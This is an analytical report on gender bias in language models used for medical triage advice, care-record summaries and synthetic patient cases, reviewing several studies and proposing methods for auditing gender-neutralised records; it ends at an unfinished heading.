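According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the university's own account of the study, advice to manage at home became 7 to 9 percent more common after all nine edits. In the paper, that range covers changes in either direction. When gender was removed, 3.1 of the 7.4 points of change were towards managing at home, and the rest were apparently towards more care.

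The researchers repeated the experiment at temperature zero, but the results are hard to use. They write that they assumed advice on unedited messages never changed, but their table lists a 24% change rate for those messages on all three questions. If 24% is a real noise floor, removing gender added 5.5 percentage points on the question about managing at home, while typos added only 0.8. Removing gender would then have a much larger effect than typos, contrary to the main results.

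Gourabathina and colleagues also measured diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases. Removing gender lowered accuracy by 8.5 points when the models read the written case, and by 7.3 to 7.6 points when the information came from a conversation. Every other edit lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 5 to 9 points.

The conversations suggest that these losses had a common cause other than the wording. In each conversation, one model plays the patient by reading the edited case and answering the doctor model's questions in its own words. Its answers should contain few of the typos or extra spaces added to the case, yet accuracy in the longer conversations still fell by 6.5 points after typos and 9.1 points after extra spaces.

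### Whether women still fared worse

MIT News reports that the models made about 7% more errors for female patients "even when the researchers removed all gender cues". The paper gives the 7% figure for messages that had extra spaces but still stated the patient's gender. Its text gives no figure for the gender-neutral messages.

The paper reports that advice about seeing a clinician was worse for women after most of the edits. But in the diagnostic test, removing or swapping gender narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women. Some gap may well have remained in the neutral messages, but the published figures don't support the claim that it was 7%.

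Leftover gender markers probably don't explain any remaining gap. The printed example of a neutral record contains the line "Gender: male", although the patient was originally a woman. But in the example with extra spaces, "male" also appears in the middle of words, so the line is probably a typesetting fault. The researchers also asked the models to guess each patient's gender from the neutral text, and the best model was right only 55% of the time. Overlooked pronouns would have made guessing much easier.

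The poor guesses also make it less likely that the models recognised women through proxies. A model could still respond to a way of writing that is more common among women without connecting it to gender. In *Evaluating Differences in GPT-4 Treatment by Gender in Healthcare Applications* (Pan, 2025), people compared GPT-4's answers to medical questions with its answers to gender-swapped versions. The answers differed by the original patient's gender, with more supportive resources for women and more emergency care for men. Proxies could cause this, but so could men and women asking about different problems.

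Even a model that ignored gender could be less accurate for women than for men if the women's medical problems were harder to judge. Swapping the patient's gender helps test this explanation because each case keeps its medical content. *Sense and Sensitivity*, a later study from the same research group, reports accuracy by the patient's original gender. When judging whether patients needed to see a clinician, the medical model MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men. After the swap, it was still 5.5 points less accurate on cases that had originally described women than on those that had originally described men.

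If the two effects add up, about 7 points of MedGemma's original gap came from the cases and 1.5 from the stated gender. The margins of error are around 5 points, so this split is rough, but most of the gap seems to have come from the cases. The study doesn't report the same breakdown for cases with gender removed.

Gourabathina and colleagues favour another explanation, that a model's advice depends on the gender it infers. When they grouped patients by the gender each model inferred, they again found gaps between the two groups. But the inferred genders were nearly unrelated to the patients' real ones, so they must have depended on something else in the case. For instance, GPT-4 never advised urgent action for a cancer patient it had inferred was a woman. Inferring that a patient was a woman may have made it less likely to advise urgent action, or it may have inferred "male" whenever a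 case sounded urgent. The second would be a stereotype about urgent cases, but it would not affect anyone's advice.

### The same edit with physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity* used GPT-4o to rewrite text from five sources without gender: Reddit posts, the OncQA cancer records, short clinical reasoning cases, licensing exam questions and dermatology cases. Five models answered the same three yes-or-no questions about care, as did ten physicians for 671 of the cases. Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority answer on the original text counted as correct for every version.

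The first row below gives accuracy on the original text, averaged over the three questions. The other rows show by how many percentage points accuracy changed after gender was removed.

| Text | Physicians | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | MedGemma-27B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90.5% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 74.2% | 89.9% | 78.1% |
| All sources, gender removed | −2.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 | −4.4 | −11.2 | −15.7 |
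| Reddit posts | −4.6 | −7.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −12.5 | −17.8 |
| Cancer records | −5.4 | −12.6 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −8.1 | −9.2 |
| Reasoning cases | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −17.1 |
| Exam and dermatology cases | −0.9 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −4.5 | −13.8 | −14.3 |

Llama's accuracy fell only slightly, about as much as the physicians' did. GPT-4o's and the physicians' accuracy both fell most on the Reddit posts and cancer records, which contain messages from patients. GPT-4o's drop of 12.6 points on the cancer records is uncertain because only 58 of those cases had physician answers.

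DeepSeek's losses are too uniform to attribute to gender. Its accuracy in judging whether the patient should see a clinician was 82.8% on the originals. It fell to 59.5% with gender removed, 59.6% with gender swapped, 61.8% with a colourful tone and 59.0% with an uncertain tone. Such different edits are unlikely to have such similar effects unless something common to all the rewritten texts caused them, perhaps GPT-4o's rewriting or the way the researchers ran the model. A further problem with the exam and dermatology figures is that, judging by the confidence intervals, DeepSeek's and MedGemma's scores on the originals cover fewer than half as many cases as their scores on the neutral versions.

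The paper describes GPT-4o as more sensitive to tone than to gender, but the researchers changed the tone only in the Reddit posts and cancer records. GPT-4o lost 10.1 points on the Reddit posts and 10.3 on the cancer records when they made the tone colourful, compared with 7.1 and 12.6 when they removed gender. The two edits were therefore about equally disruptive on these sources.

The table's scores for models and physicians are hard to compare directly because the physicians' answers on the original versions helped decide which answers were correct, which raises their baseline score. Different physicians read the neutral version, and they would probably have scored somewhat lower even if the text had been unchanged. The small drop in the physicians' score may therefore have nothing to do with gender.

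The physicians' majority answers also changed more often than their accuracy implies. After gender was removed, the majority answer changed in about 23% of cases on managing at home, 10% on seeing a clinician and 11% on tests and referrals. Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between physicians, because different physicians read the two versions. Having a second group read the unchanged originals would have shown how often majority answers differ when the text is the same.

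The researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority stayed the same. With gender removed, GPT-4o lost 2.1 points on these cases, Llama 1.5, Qwen 11.4 and DeepSeek 15.8, while the physicians gained 0.3. The physicians were bound to look stable because the cases were selected for that, but the result makes it unlikely that the models' losses came only from rewrites that changed the medical problem.

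The two studies also differ in the direction of the errors. In the 2025 experiment, the edits generally increased the number of patients for whom models wrongly recommended managing at home. In the later one, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. Removing gender doesn't seem to shift all models in the same direction, whether towards more care or less.

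### The sex that models assign to neutral cases

A model may treat a patient as a man or a woman even when the text is gender-neutral. In the forced-choice test by Tsintsiper and colleagues, each of the four models judged every case ten times at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. DeepSeek and Claude answered "female" about 60% of the time, less often than GPT-4o mini but more often than Gemini, which leaned male. Changing the temperature moved these shares by no more than two percentage points.

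The answers varied far more by medical specialty. The table gives the share of "female" answers at temperature 0.5.

| Specialty | Answered "female" |
|---|---|
| Psychiatry, rheumatology, haematology | 100% for all four models |
| Endocrinology | 60% to 100% |
| Pulmonology (lung disease) | 45% for Claude, 0% to 5% for the others |
| Cardiology, urology | 0% for all four models |

These percentages are weaker evidence about specialties than they appear, because the 50 cases cover 44 specialties and most specialties have only one case. The endocrinology and pulmonology figures are each based on two cases run ten times. A share of 100% may only mean that a model gave the same answer to one case ten times. The paper also contradicts itself on cardiology, which it describes as always male in the results and frequently female in the discussion.

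The overall shares are also less certain than the paper's confidence intervals suggest, because the ten answers to each case are not independent. With 50 cases, the margin of error is about 13 or 14 points, so GPT-4o mini's 70% is a clear lean, but the shares for Claude and DeepSeek could be due to chance.

Real differences in disease rates could explain why every psychiatry answer was "female". Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that they can't, since women outnumber men among people with depression or anxiety by at most about two to one. But if a model has learned this ratio and has to pick one sex, its best guess is "female" every time, just as its best guess is "male" for every manual worker in the Nantes records.

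When models write the cases themselves, they exaggerate sex differences in who gets a disease. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 invented were women, compared with about 66% of real patients. Models also rarely leave a patient's sex unspecified. In *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions*, only 27 of 1,692 model-written patient descriptions left it out, and most of the others described males.

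In a second test, Tsintsiper and colleagues allowed the models to abstain. At temperature 0.5, Gemini abstained in 80% of its answers and split the rest equally between "male" and "female". When forced to choose, it had answered "male" 63% of the time. The excess of "male" answers therefore came from cases where Gemini abstained when allowed to, which suggests that it was defaulting to "male" rather than inferring gender from the symptoms.

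Tsintsiper and colleagues asked for diagnoses for only the male and female versions of each case. Adding the neutral version, as Wong did for one headache case, would show whether diagnoses for the neutral version were closer to the man's or the woman's.

### How models might read "they"

"They are on immunotherapy" could describe a patient whose gender is missing from the record, a non-binary patient or several people. Gourabathina and colleagues used this kind of wording in 2025 to represent non-binary patients and others who use gender-neutral pronouns. *Sense and Sensitivity* calls text edited in much the same way "gender-anonymous", meaning that the patient's gender is missing. Neither study tested how the models interpreted the wording.

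The word "they" doesn't seem to cause models much trouble. If it lowered their accuracy, removing gender should do more harm than swapping it, because a swapped case still has "he" or "she". In *Sense and Sensitivity*, removing gender lowered accuracy by at most about two points more than swapping it did, and Llama's accuracy fell slightly less with removal than with swapping. Wong's neutral prompt was in the first person ("I'm 38 years old") and contained no "they", but leaving out gender still changed two models' advice.

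A neutral "they" is most likely to be mistaken for several people when a message mentions someone besides the writer. In one Reddit post, a young woman describes a seizure during which her boyfriend held her and laid her on the floor. She refers to herself as "I", so neutralising the post would mainly change the words for other people. "He laid me down" would become "they laid me down", which could seem to mean several people because the post also mentions her parents and a nurse practitioner. The printed gender-swapped version of this post changed the nurse practitioner from "she" to "he", so the edits do affect other people. Neither study checked whether models correctly identified which person was meant.

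There is even less evidence on non-binary patients. In *MISGENDERED*, Hossain and Dev (2023) told models which pronouns a person used and asked them to fill in a missing one. The models were right only 34.2% of the time for gender-neutral pronouns such as "they". Hossain and Dev attribute this partly to how rarely non-binary pronouns appear in training text. Those models are now very old, and choosing a pronoun is a different task from giving medical advice.

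Researchers could test how current models interpret "they" by comparing a case that uses it with three other versions of the same case: one that repeats "the patient", one with the field "Gender: not recorded" and one with "Gender: non-binary". The last version would also test how models treat non-binary patients, which researchers can't learn from records that merely omit gender.

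## Gender differences that models add when they summarise or write records

A model may introduce gender differences when it rewrites a gender-neutral record. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, report that dozens of English local authorities are piloting "digital scribes", which record and transcribe care assessments, then summarise them in standard templates. The next person or model to read the record may see only the summary.

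Some models introduce gender differences when they summarise or write records. Google's Gemma mentioned health problems more often in summaries of men's care records than in summaries of women's records that were otherwise identical, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no measurable difference. French models that wrote cases from a list of symptoms almost always gave the patient a gender, even when the list didn't specify one, and made the patient a man about twice as often as a woman.

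### Care records of 617 older people

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used "pen portraits" of older people's care needs, each 200 to 500 words long and written by social workers in London between 2010 and 2020. Rickman left out portraits about domestic violence and those that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

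As in the Bordeaux study, a model wrote the gender-swapped versions. Llama 3 first copied each portrait, correcting typing errors, and then swapped the gendered words, for example changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith". Rickman discarded any pair whose two versions differed in the number or length of their sentences, not counting gendered words, which left 617 pairs.

Four models then summarised both versions: Llama 3 and Gemma, both from 2024, and two 2019 models, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each model wrote summaries at six length limits, and together they produced 29,616.

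### Sentiment and topics

Rickman first compared sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording is, using programs that score each sentence. Before scoring the summaries, Rickman tested three of these programs on the original pairs and dropped one because it gave the male and female versions significantly different scores, although only the gender had changed. Without this check, bias in the program would have looked like bias in the summaries.

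The other two programs rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men, by 0.042 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. For T5, the summaries of men were rated very slightly more positive. These differences are small, and the two programs' ratings hardly agreed (correlation 0.09).

A summary of a care record can sound more positive because it leaves out illnesses, so a more positive summary is not necessarily better for the patient. This seems to be part of the reason Gemma's summaries sounded more positive. Rickman drew up lists of words on four topics and counted them in the summaries. The table shows how much more often each model used these words for men than for women.

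| Topic | Gemma | Llama 3 | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | +4.7% | −0.6% | 0.0% | +1.3% |
| Mental health | +8.1% | −0.6% | +6.0% | −3.3% |
| Physical appearance | +9.9% | −0.5% | +1.5% | −1.6% |
| Subjective words, such as "dirty" or "rude" | 0.0% | −1.3% | +5.7% | +3.8% |

Only Gemma's first three differences and BART's difference in subjective words were statistically significant. Gemma's 4.7% difference amounts to one extra physical health word in every five or six summaries of men, so most pairs would look similar on this measure.

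The tests also make the topic differences look more certain than they are, because they treat every word as independent evidence. But each model summarised the same record six times, and a summary that mentions dementia once may well mention it again. Rickman found a similar pattern for Gemma in about 400 invented records, which is reassuring.

### How Gemma described men and women

The summaries for women and men differed more in individual words than in topics. Gemma used 34 words significantly more often for one gender, BART 21, T5 two and Llama 3 none. The biggest difference was in "text", which Gemma used 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. It often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man.

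Gemma also described men's disabilities more directly than women's. It used "unable" 373 times for men versus 276 for women, "complex" 167 times versus 105, and "disabled" 18 times versus once. It also used "able" more often for men, so it did not simply present men as less capable. In one pair of summaries that both mention dementia, the man "is unable to meet his needs at home", while the woman "requires assistance with daily living activities".

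Both descriptions could be true of the same person, but a care manager might reasonably conclude from them that the man needs a care home and the woman needs a visiting carer. In another pair, Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but described the woman's only as "health complications". Rickman chose these examples to illustrate the differences, so they are probably starker than most.

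When only one summary in a pair names a diagnosis, the model has either left it out of one or invented it in the other. Unlike a triage score, a summary can be checked against its source. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that was missing from the original. The differences in Gemma's summaries therefore came mostly from omissions. Every summary has to leave something out, but Gemma should not have left out more about women's health than about men's.

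The gap between men and women may arise because an opening sentence about "the text" uses up part of a summary's limited length. If so, the gap should shrink as the limit rises. Rickman found no sign of this in the sentiment scores, but did not report the same test for health words.

The older models more often chose different facts for men and women. BART ended one woman's summary by stating that she makes unwise decisions about her care, but left this out of the man's summary. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, too few for a statistical test to detect a difference. BART also used "disabled" 18 times for women and never for men, whereas Gemma used the word more for men. Each record was summarised six times, so BART's 18 uses could come from as few as three records.

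Llama 3 summarised the same pairs and went through the same tests, so its result makes it unlikely that Gemma's differences come from faults in the swapped records. The result doesn't prove that Llama 3 is unbiased, because counting words can miss differences in tone or emphasis. Both models are small and well behind those available in late 2026, so neither result is a guide to how a current model would behave.

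### Whether anyone would notice

Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but that it is unclear which models they use. The number of people Gemma's bias affects is therefore unknown.

Social workers are supposed to check what these tools write. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) describes interviews with social workers, some of whom spent a few minutes checking and others hours. They had caught serious errors, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. Parker warns that a slight but persistent gender bias might be harder to spot. Someone checking a woman's summary has no equivalent summary about a man to compare it with, and every sentence in it may be accurate.

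### From a list of terms to a French case

Ducel and colleagues studied the reverse of the Nantes conversion, turning a list of facts into ordinary sentences. They trained seven models on 2,048 real clinical cases, 51% of them about men. They then gave the models a patient's age and a list of symptoms, procedures and test results, and asked for a clinical case in French. The prompts covered ten disorders and described the patient as a man, as a woman or without stating a gender. The models wrote 21,000 cases.

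The researchers' software assigns each generated patient a gender based on whether masculine or feminine word forms are more common. It ignores anatomy, so it can classify a patient with a prostate as a woman.

When the prompt gave no gender, 64.4% of the cases were masculine, 33.5% were feminine and 0.3% were neutral, with the rest ambiguous. A hospital that removes gender from its fields and asks a model like these for a French summary will therefore almost always get one that genders the patient. Some of the masculine cases may use "le patient" as the default form without implying a man, which the software cannot detect. But a model that later processes the case would receive the same masculine forms either way.

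The second column below leaves out ambiguous and neutral cases. The last column shows how often the models failed to follow a gender stated in the prompt.

| Disorder | Men among generated patients, no gender given | Men among real patients | Stated gender not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 89% | 60% | 7.7% |
| Prostate cancer | 89% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Sickle-cell anaemia | 87% | 47% | 11.8% |
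| Bladder cancer | 83% | 80% | 10.9% |
| COVID-19 | 79% | 62% | 10.0% |
| Colon cancer | 76% | 50% | 8.6% |
| Depression | 64% | 33% | 7.3% |
| Osteoporosis | Over 50% | 30% | 6.5% |
| Ovarian cancer | 13% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Breast cancer | 11% | 1% | 23.8% |

For heart attacks, the models generated about 8.1 men for every woman, while the real ratio is 1.5 to 1. That result could exaggerate a real difference, but the results for depression and osteoporosis can't, because most real patients with these conditions are women. The models seem to have defaulted to a male patient unless the disorder was strongly associated with women. Their training cases don't explain this, since they were split almost evenly between men and women. However, the terms in the prompts came from real cases, so a term that acts as a proxy for gender could have skewed the result for a particular disorder.

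### When the gender is stated

Ducel and colleagues recommend stating the gender because it made the cases much more balanced. Even so, about 12% of cases did not match the stated gender. About 10% had the opposite gender, and the other 2% had ambiguous markers. The software's 2% error rate can explain only a small part of these mismatches.

Breast cancer had the highest override rate, and the vast majority of its overrides changed a man into a woman. Half of the prompts that stated a gender described men. If nine in ten overrides affected men, the models changed or obscured the gender of about 43% of the men with breast cancer. Men do get breast cancer, though rarely, and a model that later read such a case would assess the patient using the wrong or an unclear gender.

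If a prompt describes a man with ovarian cancer, a model might change the patient's gender because the description looks like a mistake. As Ducel and colleagues point out, the patient could be a transgender man, and the model would then be misgendering him. An apparent mistake in the prompt can't explain the results for heart attacks, where the models failed to follow the stated gender in one case out of 13.

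The models also lost some of the medical content. A search found only about two-thirds of the supplied terms in the finished cases, though it may have missed terms that the models had paraphrased. It found 68% in masculine cases and 64% in feminine ones, a gap that was not statistically significant and may reflect the low shares for breast and ovarian cancer.

### The gender mix of synthetic records

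Some models can write patient records from only the name of a disease. Researchers can share these synthetic records, or train other models on them, without exposing real patients. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, generated 140,000 of them with seven open models. For high blood pressure, 95.7% of the patients in Llama 2-13B's records were men, compared with 52.2% of real patients. For rheumatoid arthritis, 99.2% were women, compared with 74.1% of real patients.

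Any one of these records would look plausible on its own, and the fault is visible only across the whole collection. A thousand of Llama 2's records on high blood pressure include 42 women, while a realistic sample would include about 478. Training data made from these records would contain very few women with the condition, and a bias audit that used them would have few women's records to test.

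Llama 2 is now very old, but later models have the same problem. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, generated 36,000 cases with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer. Across 18 conditions, the share of women was typically 27 percentage points too low for o3-mini and 23 points too low for DeepSeek. A small sample of DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned which groups a disease was "more prevalent in" but never used actual figures. If a model always chooses the more likely gender, the other almost disappears from its cases, as with the invented US workers.

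### Checks after each rewriting step

After a model rewrites a record, a pipeline should compare the explicit gender markers in the two versions. If Mrs Carter's neutral fields come back as "un infirmier retraité" (a retired male nurse), the model has added a gender, and it is incorrect. If her original note comes back with "he", the model has overridden a stated gender. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, applies a similar standard to news summaries, requiring an unbiased summary to name the main character and add no unrelated gendered content.

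The medical content needs its own check, because Gemma's summaries could get every "Mrs" and "she" right and still omit a diagnosis. Software can list the diagnoses and limitations in the original and look for each one in the summary. Comparing omissions between real women's and men's records is not enough, because their illnesses differ. The pipeline's developers should also summarise gender-swapped pairs of records and count which version lost each fact. If the summariser ran 100 times on each version of Mrs Carter's note and kept her osteoporosis in 80 summaries of the woman and 95 of the man, the difference would be unlikely to be chance, but a single summary could not show it.

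The order of the steps also matters, because neutralising Gemma's summaries would replace "she" and "Mrs" but leave "requires assistance" for the woman and "unable" for the man. Neutralising the notes first avoids this by making the male and female versions of each note identical. The summariser can still add a gender, as the French models did, so the check for gender markers has to be repeated on the summary.

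If a later model gives Mr and Mrs Carter different triage scores, the cause could be their stated gender or the different content of their summaries. Developers can test this by changing only the gendered words in Mrs Carter's summary to masculine ones and having the model score it again. If her score doesn't change, and repeated runs give the same result, the summariser is the more likely source of the difference.

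## Preparing records for a gender bias audit

To separate the effect of a record's format from the effect of its wording, an auditor needs four versions of every record: free text and structured fields, each in the original and in neutral wording. The auditor then compares gender-swapped pairs within each version to see whether the patient's gender changes the model's clinical output.

Studies often don't separate such effects. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies of bias and judged that seven had dealt with confounding factors poorly or unclearly. Seven of the 24 studies tried to reduce bias, but they used prompts or debiasing algorithms, so they offer little guidance on how to edit a record.

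### Four versions of each record

The French format comparison lacked neutral free text. A complete set for one line of Mrs Carter's record would look like this:

| | Original wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "She is a retired nurse and lives with her husband." | "The patient is a retired nurse and lives with a spouse." |
| Fields | Last occupation: nurse; Retired: yes; Lives with: husband | Last occupation: nurse; Retired: yes; Lives with: spouse |

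All four versions contain the same facts. The neutral fields use "spouse" instead of "yes", so neutralising the wording doesn't also remove information. The original free text repeats the patient's gender more often than the original fields do, which is hard to avoid because sentences need pronouns and fields don't.

Suppose an auditor prepares 1,000 records this way, half of them from women. The auditor leaves out the sex field and asks a model to guess each patient's gender. The numbers below are invented.

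| Correct guesses | Original wording | Neutral wording | Effect of neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 96% | 70% | −26 points |
| Fields | 94% | 60% | −34 points |
| Effect of using fields | −2 points | −10 points | |

Neutral wording lowers accuracy by 30 points on average, and fields lower it by 6. The interaction is the difference between the two wording effects, −34 − (−26) = −8 points, or equivalently between the two format effects, −10 − (−2) = −8 points. In this example, fields hide gender better once the gendered words are gone, because a single word such as "husband" reveals the patient's gender in either format.

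An auditor who tested only the original wording would have concluded that format hardly matters. Comparing only the original free text with the neutral fields would have shown a 36-point drop, but the auditor couldn't have told how much of it came from format and how much from wording. The sample also has to be large enough, because the margin of error on the interaction is about 14 points with 100 records and 5 points with 1,000, if the four percentages are treated as independent.

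Fields can also be laid out in several ways. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the same triage data as a natural paragraph and in three plainer layouts. For 580 Korean patients, F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.511 with the paragraph, 0.569 with commas between the items and 0.499 with line breaks. For 1,000 Boston patients, all four layouts scored between 0.580 and 0.585. The study measured accuracy, not gender bias, but the Korean results show that scores can differ more between two field layouts than between either layout and ordinary sentences. An auditor should use the layout of the system under test, or try several.

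### Adding gender-swapped pairs

An auditor swaps the patient's sex in a record and measures how the model's clinical output changes, but a fully neutral record contains nothing to swap. The auditor can therefore state the patient's sex once in every version, as "Sex: female" in structured records and "The patient is female" in free-text notes. The neutral versions then contain only this one explicit marker of sex, while the original versions also contain all the gendered wording.

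Building paired records from one template prevents accidental differences between them. Tsintsiper and colleagues wrote each case with placeholders for the sex and the pronouns, then filled them in to produce male, female and neutral versions. Bellibatlu and colleagues put the patient's details in a single line with the same grammar and number of words in every version. In an earlier design, the form of the line had varied with the patient's language, so the effects of the two could not be separated.

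*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes another method, which starts from a case with no personal details and adds one phrase at a time. For gender, comparing the "female" version with the "male" version is safer than comparing either with the original case, because adding any phrase may change a model's output.

The next table gives invented triage results for 10,000 pairs in each version.

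| Version | Woman scored less urgent | Man scored less urgent | Flip rate | Net shift against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, original | 750 | 350 | 11% | +4 points |
| Free text, neutral | 600 | 400 | 10% | +2 points |
| Fields, original | 800 | 500 | 13% | +3 points |
| Fields, neutral | 750 | 450 | 12% | +3 points |

Neutral wording reduces the net shift from 4 points to 2 in free text but doesn't change it in structured fields. Its average effect is therefore −1 point, and the interaction, the difference between its effects in the two formats, is 0 − (−2) = +2 points. Using fields instead of free text lowers the shift by 1 point with the original wording and raises it by 1 point with neutral wording. The average effect of format is therefore zero, even though format changes the shift with both wordings.

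In this example, neutral free text has the smallest gender difference in triage, although gender was harder to guess from neutral fields. A hospital that used only the guessing test to choose its format would have chosen neutral fields, which have a larger gender difference in triage.

Detecting effects this small requires many records. The margin of error on the interaction is about 1.3 points with 10,000 pairs and about 4 points with 1,000. To test the direction within one version, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the exact McNemar test, which calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 750 to 350 would be if flips were equally likely in either direction. This test needs only one run of each record. Measuring how much gender affects an individual patient's score requires repeated runs.

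### Running unchanged and reworded records

The auditor should run all four versions of each record through every model at least twice, with the settings the hospital will use. A noise floor measured on one version may not apply to another, since a model's output may vary more between runs when the record contains less information.

The measured floor also depends on which cases are used. Bellibatlu and colleagues first measured a floor of 13.6% on four cases, then 8.7% on sixteen. In the larger test, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision gave the same answer in all ten runs, so the instability came from the other 21. A sample of clear-cut cases would make a model look more stable than it is on difficult ones.

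Taking the majority answer from five runs lowered the floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. This makes gender effects easier to detect, but the results then apply to majority answers. If the hospital will run the model only once per record, the audit should also report results for single answers.

Neutralisation rewords a lot of text, so the audit also needs a control for rewording. Yang and colleagues paraphrased patient messages and cancer records to different degrees and asked a small Llama model whether each patient could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% of the tokens changed 14% of the answers. Neutralising a French note could therefore change more answers than neutralising an English one, because French marks gender on more words, even if gender had no effect on the model's answers.

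A fair control for gender-neutral rewording is a paraphrase that keeps the gendered words and changes about the same share of the text. Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to reanalyse an earlier experiment with 100 cases, in which researchers had edited the patient's gender or the tone of the text. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect of the edit exceeded the noise from repeated runs, but in only two of those 14 did it also exceed the effect of paraphrasing. Neither removing nor swapping gender had an effect distinguishable from that of paraphrasing.

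With only 100 cases, the reanalysis could have missed a small effect of gender. Paraphrasing can also accidentally alter medical meaning, which sets the threshold for finding a gender effect too high. To check that their method could detect a real change, Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. An audit should include a question like this, because a null result means little if the test can't detect an obvious change.

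### Checking the edited records

Five checks on the records themselves should come before any clinical results:

1. **Compare the texts after blinding.** Software should remove the sex statement and every other explicit marker from both versions of a pair and confirm that the results match character for character. Any remaining difference comes from the editing and could cause a flip.
2. **Make the text and the fields agree.** The swap instructions in *Sense and Sensitivity* covered the "Gender" field in the cancer records as well as the wording. In some real records, the field and the note disagree because the patient is transgender. The auditor should keep those records unaltered and test them separately.
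3. **Read the field labels and the prompt.** Neutral values may not be enough if the labels beside them are masculine, as some were in the French fields. The instructions to the model need the same check.
4. **Try to recover gender.** The auditor should train a classifier on the neutral records, test it on different patients, and ask a capable language model to guess as well. Success doesn't necessarily mean that the editing failed. If the classifier relies on a missed pronoun, the editor should fix it. If it relies on osteoporosis, removing the clue would damage the record.
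5. **Have clinicians compare the versions.** They should check diagnoses, drugs, doses and negations such as "no chest pain" against the original. The auditor should count errors separately for women's and men's records, because an editing tool that damages one group's records more could create a difference in the results.

Clinicians should also decide before the audit where sex may legitimately change the answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues listed these cases in advance, including which direction of difference would be defensible. Young and Matthews kept patients with pregnancy or testicular, ovarian, prostate and cervical complaints in their sample and excluded them only when building the swapped pairs, so these patients can still be tested separately with their sex stated.

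### What the sex field records

Before swapping a field called "Sex", an auditor has to find out what the field records. HL7 (2023), an organisation that develops standards for exchanging health records, separates five kinds of information in its Gender Harmony guide. The table applies them to a transgender man early in his transition. The scan is HL7's example, and the other entries are invented.

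| Information | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | The person's own sense of their gender, which only they can report | Man |
| Sex parameter for clinical use | The settings or normal ranges that suit a particular test or treatment | Female-typical, for a scan |
| Recorded sex or gender | What a document or an existing system contains | F, from an insurance record |
| Name to use | The name staff should use | Daniel |
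| Pronouns | The pronouns staff should use | He, him |

If staff have used one "sex" field for both sex and gender, HL7 suggests passing it on as "recorded sex or gender". It should not be used as the patient's gender identity or as HL7's "sex parameter for clinical use". If a model's output changes when an auditor swaps the value in this field, the auditor can conclude only that the model responds to the recorded label, not to the patient's biology or identity.

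A patient can also have several clinical parameters at once, because the right one depends on the test. Using a single neutral "sex" field instead would lose this information, so the original entries should stay available.

The guide helps less with free text. It defines pronouns only for English and excludes titles such as "Mrs" from its scope. A French hospital could follow it fully and still have many feminine endings in its notes. The guide is also informative, not compulsory, though Australia's digital health agency still listed HL7's first version as active in November 2025.

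### Neutral test records and original hospital notes

An audit of neutralised records does not measure gender bias in a system that reads the original notes. In the invented triage results, the net shift was 2 points with neutral free text and 4 with the original. A hospital that tested the neutral version and then used the original notes would have underestimated the gender difference by half. An audit of neutralised records could also overestimate the difference, because neutralisation can make a model less stable or less accurate.

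Results from gender-neutral records apply to a hospital if it runs the same neutralisation software on every note before the model receives it. The test records should still contain the mistakes the software normally makes. The French and intensive-care researchers edited records by hand, but a busy emergency department could not, so an audit on hand-corrected records would make the department's system look better than it is.

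Published guidance supports testing the data the system will use. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, set out 29 recommendations known as STANDING Together, after a consultation that reached more than 350 people in 58 countries. The recommendations are voluntary unless a regulator or funder adopts them. Several bear directly on edited records:

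- The people who prepare a dataset should document how they recorded sex and gender, whether patients reported it themselves, and how many entries are "unknown" or "other".
- They should explain any changes to the data, and it is good practice to supply both the modified and the unmodified versions.
- Developers should report any difference between the purpose of the dataset and the intended use of the system, with its implications.
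- They should disclose whether the system uses characteristics such as sex, including through proxies.
- They should report performance for each relevant group, with a measure of uncertainty.

For a gender audit, the second recommendation means keeping all four versions of each record, with the code and prompts that produced them, so that someone else can check whether a surprising result came from the model or from the editing.

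### Should the model receive the patient's sex?

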